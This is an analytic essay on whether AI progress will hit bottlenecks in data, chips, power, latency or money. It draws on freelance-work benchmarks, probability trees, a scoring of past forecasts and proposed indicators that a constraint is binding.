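Work that clients have paid for is the best check on whether benchmark gains measure general ability. The Remote Labor Index has 240 such projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 each. People compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's version.

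The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects when the test launched in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the July figure as 16.1 per cent. Part of the gain came from better software, including a second agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its prices were higher.

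These results can test whether the ECI predicts anything beyond familiar kinds of benchmark. The table lists the models with a score on both.

| Model | ECI | Freelance projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 146.9 | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.8% |

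The two rankings of the seven models nearly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The sample is small, the lowest scores are based on a handful of projects, and newer models had better software. Epoch AI also collects the freelance results, so those results may have slightly influenced the index. Even so, models that do better on ordinary benchmarks clearly tend to do better at paid design and data work, which would be surprising if benchmark gains came mostly from memorisation.

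Fable 5 failed more than four in five projects, a level of ability that could not be inferred from its score on SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety showed three of the model's better-looking results (a ring, an animated advertisement and a floor plan) and judged that none would be acceptable as finished work.

Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants and gathered the files, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

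### Code that people would merge, and a robot body

Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, designed FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI's changes into their software. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent on version 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026. This was the best result in Anthropic's comparison the following month, but about half the score an older Claude model got on SWE-bench Verified. The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much automatic tests overstate ability, but it is large, even though coding is the field where AI companies have trained their models hardest.

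In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Moving a body is very different from answering exam questions, and skill at it is hard to explain as recall. But outsiders don't know whether the model's training included robot simulations, and a simulator leaves out much of what makes real robots hard to control.

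### What remains of the complaint

It is no longer true that models mainly remember things. They have produced proofs that nobody had written down, learned games that nobody had explained to them and steered a humanoid through a simulator. But a benchmark score is still a poor guide to whether a model can do a job. Models can score 95 per cent on a well-known coding test, while maintainers would reject about half of their changes on a newer one.

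Success on the Remote Labor Index is flat or slightly higher for freelance projects that took people longer. This contradicts the skeptic's explanation that models do poorly at real work because the tasks are long. If the main cause were small errors piling up, as in the 50-step example, longer projects would fail more often. Models can finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail at quick jobs such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game.

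This suggests that models are held back more by missing skills than by difficulty sustaining long work, at least on projects of this size. They are general enough to improve at many kinds of work at once, but success at one kind does not yet imply success at another.

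## How to reason about a bottleneck in advance

The next limit on progress could be the skills that models still lack, or it could be text, chips, electricity or money. People have predicted for years that one of these would run out, and most of the predictions whose dates have passed were wrong. Many failed because the word "bottleneck" can describe several different situations.

### Kinds of bottleneck

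Spending more can't remove a hard limit, whereas a rising cost stops progress only when people stop paying. A success rate, for example, can't go above 100 per cent, but developers can pay for more electricity. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimated that by 2030 the power supply for a large training run would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips, and that companies could expand it within three to five years of deciding to.

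Rising costs end some trends. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s largely because airlines preferred to save fuel. But people will sometimes spend a great deal anyway. The pro-scaling side in *Will scaling work?* points out that British railway investment reached 7 per cent of GDP in 1847.

It also matters whether one input can replace another. If two inputs are interchangeable, output depends on their weighted sum:

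Y = aX + bZ

If two inputs can substitute for each other, output can be written as Y = aX + bZ, where X and Z are the amounts of the inputs and a and b are what a unit of each contributes. A shortage of X then does little harm as long as Z is plentiful. For example, a developer who loses access to one news archive can usually use another instead.

If neither input can replace the other, output depends on whichever is scarcer:

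Y = min(X/a, Z/b)

Here a and b are the amounts of each input that one unit of output requires. Chips and electricity are inputs of this kind. An H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment. A site with 100,000 H100s and 85 megawatts of power can therefore run only 50,000 of them, and buying more chips won't increase that number.

Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between. Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that making AI researchers 1.6 times as productive would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs compute. In the common formula Y = X^s × Z^(1−s), with X as labour, this implies an s of about 0.39. Making researchers four times as productive would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

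Forecasters also confuse upper bounds with best estimates, as the skeptic did with the figure of 10³⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's study gave separate figures for chips. Its best estimate was that manufacturers could supply enough chips by 2030 for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Its upper bound was between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which assumes that TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, would use all its most advanced production lines for AI and leave no capacity on them for phones or laptops.

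A shortage under today's methods may disappear when the methods change. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. With the same efficiency and training time, a run with 5,000 times as much compute would need 135 gigawatts, nearly seven times what all American data centres were using in 2024. Epoch AI expected such a run to need only about 6 gigawatts, because by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic would double that efficiency, and the training would be spread over three times as long. But new methods can't remove every shortage, since no method can extract a fact that the text neither states nor implies.

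A lack of public evidence that a method works counts more heavily against it when a success would probably have become public. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50 per cent chance that self-play works, and thinks a working method would have had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of no success should lower the estimate only to 44 per cent. If the chance of a success becoming public were 90 per cent, the estimate should fall to 9 per cent.

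AI laboratories published little in 2023, so the lack of published results was weak evidence against synthetic data and self-play. The experiments in which GPT-4 did worse after reviewing its own answers were real evidence, but only against using a model that way.

### A probability tree for the stall

In a probability tree, a forecaster estimates the probability of each step of an argument, assuming the earlier steps have come true. The tree below assumes premises 1 and 2 and divides the rest of the argument for a stall into four steps. The numbers are only illustrative.

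1. Transformative capability takes far more text than people have written (0.6).
2. Ordinary remedies, such as repetition, images and better training methods, can't make up the difference (0.7).
3. Synthetic data and self-play can't either (0.3).
4. Nothing else can, so progress stalls (0.7).

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human text is enough | 1 − 0.6 | 40% |
| Ordinary remedies fill the gap | 0.6 × 0.3 | 18% |
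| Synthetic data or self-play fills it | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 29% |
| Something else fills it | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 4% |
| Progress stalls | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 9% |

A forecaster can think three of the four steps are more likely than not and still give the whole argument less than one chance in ten. Most of the disagreement is about step 3. Giving that step a probability of 0.6 would double the probability of a stall to 18 per cent, and giving it 0.1 would cut the probability of a stall to 3 per cent.

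The calculation goes wrong if the forecaster treats the steps as independent, because they may share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that language models generalise poorly, as the skeptic suspects. If they do, every step becomes more likely.

| Step | If models generalise poorly | If they generalise well | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human text falls far short | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2. Ordinary remedies fail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
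| 3. Synthetic data and self-play fail | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 4. Nothing else works | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All four | 0.356 | 0.005 | 0.18 |

Each step has the same average probability as before, but the probability of a stall rises from 9 to 18 per cent. If steps 1 and 2 come true, that is a sign that models generalise poorly, which raises the probability of step 3 from 0.30 to 0.44.

One step can also make others less likely. A severe shortage of text would give companies a strong reason to spend more on ways round it. If that lowered the probability of step 3 to 0.2 and of step 4 to 0.5, the probability of a stall would be only 4 per cent.

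A long chain of claims can make its conclusion look less likely than it is. Someone could split a claim that is 59 per cent likely into five smaller ones that are each 90 per cent likely. A cautious forecaster who gave each one 80 per cent would put the original claim at only 33 per cent. A chain also covers only one route to the result. If there is a separate 10 per cent chance that chips, power or money stops progress, the total risk of a stall rises from 9 per cent to about 18.

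A chain that leaves out a step can mislead in the other direction. Without step 4, the tree would give 13 per cent. A detailed story tends to feel more convincing, although each added detail can only make it less probable.

Transformative AI, like the stall, depends on several conditions all holding. Companies have to keep paying for larger runs, the training has to work, and the resulting skills have to extend to work that no program can check. A 9 per cent chance of this stall therefore does not mean a 91 per cent chance of transformative AI.

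### How the 2023 debate turned out

Patel's two characters made enough specific claims for us to score them.

| Claim in 2023 | What has happened since | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Skeptic:** good text runs out in 2024 | Disclosed datasets reached 36 trillion tokens in 2025, then stopped growing | Wrong about the date |
| **Skeptic:** models can't correct their own reasoning | Models trained by reinforcement learning often do | Right then, wrong now |
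| **Skeptic:** reinforcement learning can't raise underlying ability | It mostly improves reliability in small models, but can add ability on problems just out of reach | Too strong |
| **Skeptic:** a new kind of network won't end the shortage | None has | Right so far |
| **Skeptic:** benchmark scores are levelling off | They rose quickly, even on SWE-bench and ARC | Wrong |
| **Believer:** self-play will work | Reinforcement learning works well where a program can check answers | Mostly right |
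| **Believer:** synthetic data will probably just work | It is a standard ingredient, but the measured gains are modest | Partly right |
| **Believer:** models can judge their own work well enough to learn from it | The clearest successes used programs as judges | Unproven |
| **Believer:** the scaling trend will hold for eight more orders of magnitude | Training compute has grown by fewer than two since GPT-4 | Too early to score |

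The skeptic described the models of 2023 accurately but wrongly treated their weaknesses as permanent. The believer was right about the direction of progress but expected much more of it to come from scale. The believer used "GPT-6 level" to mean a 10,000-fold scale-up of GPT-4, whereas outside estimates suggest GPT-6 Astra took about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4. The believer was only partly wrong, having also expected large gains from better training methods.

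Neither character gave probabilities. Patel did, but the 70 per cent chance of AGI by 2040 has 14 years left to run.

### The "scaling myths" of 2024

In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful case against extrapolating the trend. They argued that scaling laws predict loss, not the abilities people care about. That has held up fairly well, since Lourie and colleagues later found that scores followed loss predictably on only 39 per cent of the tasks they examined. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected self-play to help with code but not to produce endless improvement on open-ended tasks, which still fits the evidence.

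They were less accurate about data. They thought developers had already reached the limit of high-quality text when Meta's Llama 3 had used 15 trillion tokens, but disclosed datasets then more than doubled in size before levelling off. They also doubted that synthetic data could increase the volume of training text, as opposed to filling particular gaps, but later that year NVIDIA released a dataset with 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens.

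They noted that market pressure was making models smaller. That was true at the time, but the trend seems to have reversed in 2026. Todd observes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large.

Their main prediction was that scaling alone had "virtually no chance" of leading to AGI. Nobody can tell whether this was right, because developers added large-scale reinforcement learning to pretraining soon afterwards. They also said that there might be a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. The largest run has since grown by a factor of about 19, so some scaling was left, but the forecast covered such a wide range that it was unlikely to be wrong.

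### Epoch AI's study of the limits to 2030

Epoch AI's study was much easier to score because it gave numbers. Epoch examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Capacity is growing fast, but so is local opposition |
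| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Growth is within the range the study assumed |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Disclosed datasets have levelled off, and synthetic text is common |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Not yet a limit, but a later estimate is less favourable |

The study concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. The largest runs in August 2024 used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Growth of four times a year for a little over two years gives about 9 × 10²⁶, which almost exactly matches the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ from that level by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 3.5 times a year.

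**Power.** The study projected that the United States would have about 30 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for AI by 2030, and that one company could use about 8 of them for a single run. *斯坦福《2026人工智能指数报告》* (毛, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 puts worldwide capacity at 29.6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* assumes that the United States has half of the world total, which would be about 15 gigawatts. The two sources may define capacity differently, but supply seems to be keeping up. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

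**Chips.** Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30 to 100 per cent annually, and new chips to get about 44 per cent faster each year. Together, these rates imply that new computing capacity would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Since 2024, it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

The **data** estimate was the most uncertain of the four, spanning more than three orders of magnitude. The study left out synthetic data because the evidence was mixed, although it speculated that a developer could generate good training text using about as much compute as the training itself. Nobody has shown publicly that this works for pretraining at the largest scale, and the measured gains from rewriting existing text are much smaller than this would require.

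**Latency** sets a minimum time for a training run, however many chips the developer buys. The model processes text in batches and has to finish one batch before it can adjust its parameters for the next. Within a batch, the layers of the network run one after another. Each layer takes at least eight matrix multiplications, four to make predictions and four to work out corrections. At about 13.7 microseconds each, they take at least about 110 microseconds per layer per batch. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so the minimum time grows with model size.

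Larger batches would help, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from them. The study's estimated limit was therefore up to 10³² FLOP for a nine-month run, and exceeding it would require differently connected chips or a way to use larger batches. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI found in a later paper that runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP become inefficient on current hardware, because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, and estimated a lower limit of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. At fourfold growth, the largest run would pass 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2028. Latency may therefore become a problem sooner than the study implied.

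The study's forecast for 2030 has done well so far, though after two years it is too soon to confirm it. In a follow-up, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI also expected the trends to continue. It thought they were most likely to break if investors lost confidence, governments regulated AI tightly, chips or energy ran short, or AI took over much of AI research. The last of these could speed progress up.

### Almost everyone expected too little

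Predictions about the pace of progress have a clearer record than predictions about its inputs. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

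Todd's forecasts were bolder than most but still too low. Todd expected a top score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd forecast 23 per cent by the end of 2026, and models had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

Researchers' forecasts were least accurate for new mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

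Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes off unusually fast, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

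Most forecasters underestimated what models could do and what customers would pay, but they were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress. Progress sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread how scores rise. On a test where models improve by a constant percentage, going from 2 to 4 per cent is the same proportional gain as going from 10 to 20, so a score can look stuck near zero just before it climbs.

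These misses are not independent evidence, because a forecaster who underestimated reinforcement learning would have been too low on mathematics, programming and revenue. The review therefore shows one large error that many people shared, and forecasters who have now corrected for it could overshoot next time.

### What a failed prediction is worth

A run of failed predictions about bottlenecks should make us doubt the next one. Suppose two views of AI are equally likely. On the first, developers are good at getting round obstacles and a predicted bottleneck has a 5 per cent chance of being real, while on the second the chance is 30 per cent. Before any predictions have been tested, the next bottleneck has a 17.5 per cent chance of being real. After five have failed, the first view is much more likely than the other, and the chance falls to about 9 per cent.

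Failed predictions that a trend would end should lower our confidence in a new one, but not close to zero. While a trend continues, every prediction that it would already have ended has failed, even if growth is about to stop. Engineers have repeatedly extended Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past obstacles that seemed likely to end it. But clock speeds, which had also risen for decades, levelled off in the 2000s because raising them further would have made chips use too much power and produce too much heat.

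Past failed predictions are also weak evidence against a prediction that depends on a different input. Developers avoided running out of text in 2024 by learning to filter web pages better and reuse them, but those skills don't increase the supply of electricity. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow a third to a quarter as fast after 2027–2029, at about the time that natural text runs out. At that rate, a gain in compute as large as that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. Because the two shortages would arrive together, developers could not make up for the lack of text by using much more compute, as they have so far.

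### The claim that scaling is reaching its limits

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, assesses the field every five years. One of the twelve main findings in its report of 10 November 2026 is that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier towards models that reason for longer (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The 12-member panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data, thinks that compute for leading models costs too much, and expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

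The part about compute describes a rising cost that companies are still paying. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The panel also says that AI "is not yet paying its way", so this spending depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it. This dependence is a good reason to think the trend could break, but it isn't evidence that the trend has already broken.

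The part about data is more accurate as a description of today's methods. Disclosed datasets have stopped growing, but the stock of usable text is probably several times larger than any of them. Developers can also replace some of the missing text with rewritten pages and reinforcement learning.

The panel expects a shift to longer reasoning, which can make up for a shortage of text but makes a shortage of compute worse, because the model uses more compute on every answer. Epoch AI reported in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them.

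After the AI100 report came out, OpenAI published results showing that its loss fell faster in 2026, which also counts against the idea that pretraining has already stalled. The panel's claim is best read as a warning about the next few years. This fits with its final finding, that the next five years could be as surprising as the last five if the pace continues, because progress can continue while its main source changes.

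No one can score the claim as reported until it has a number and a date. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year from GPT-6 Astra, the largest run in September 2028 will be about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If that run is instead below 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, compute will have grown less than twofold a year, which would support the panel's view of compute.

### Signs that a bottleneck is binding

An input is a bottleneck when adding more of it would speed up progress and adding more of anything else would not. The signs below are meant to detect this for each input. The thresholds are rough, and most are well below recent rates so that a single bad quarter won't cross them. A rate should stay past its threshold for a year before it counts as evidence of a bottleneck.

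| Bottleneck | Sign that it is binding | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Ten times the compute lowers loss on new human writing by less than half the forecast amount, although adding fresh text still helps | Not public |
| Synthetic text | The best share of rewritten text falls below 10% in larger runs | 32% at 10²² FLOP, and rising |
| Reinforcement learning | Ten times the compute adds less than 3 points on new problems that the model solves less than half the time | OpenAI still reported gains from a tenfold increase in 2025 |
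| Work that no program can check | The best score on the Remote Labor Index rises by less than 5 points while the ECI rises by 15 | Up about 14 points from Grok 4 to Claude Fable 5, while the ECI rose by 16 |
| Chips | New computing capacity grows less than 1.5 times a year while rental prices rise | 2.5 times a year |
| Power | The record for a single site takes more than 14 months to double, and finished chips wait for electricity | 7 months |
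| Latency | The chips in the largest runs do less than a fifth of the arithmetic they are capable of | Not public |
| Money | Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic grows less than 1.5 times a year while rental prices fall | About 3 and 4 times a year |
| Any of these | The best ECI score rises by less than 6 points in a year | About 14 to 17 points a year |

The rental price of chips helps distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of money. Either would slow the growth of computing capacity, but a shortage of chips raises the price, while a loss of investors or customers lowers it. Rental prices have historically fallen by about 30 per cent a year. In spring 2026, Todd reported that they had risen by 30 per cent in four months, which suggests that chips were scarcer than money at the time.

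Local politics could limit the electricity supply for AI before engineering does. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere, so the votes will matter to AI progress only if the power capacity of the largest single site starts to take longer to double.

The test for human text needs figures that only the laboratories have. A company could run it cheaply by training two small models with the same compute, one on its usual mixture and one on that mixture plus some newly licensed human text, and comparing their losses on writing that is in neither training set. If the gap in loss widens as the models get larger, human text is becoming the bottleneck. If the gap stays near zero while progress slows, something else is causing the slowdown.
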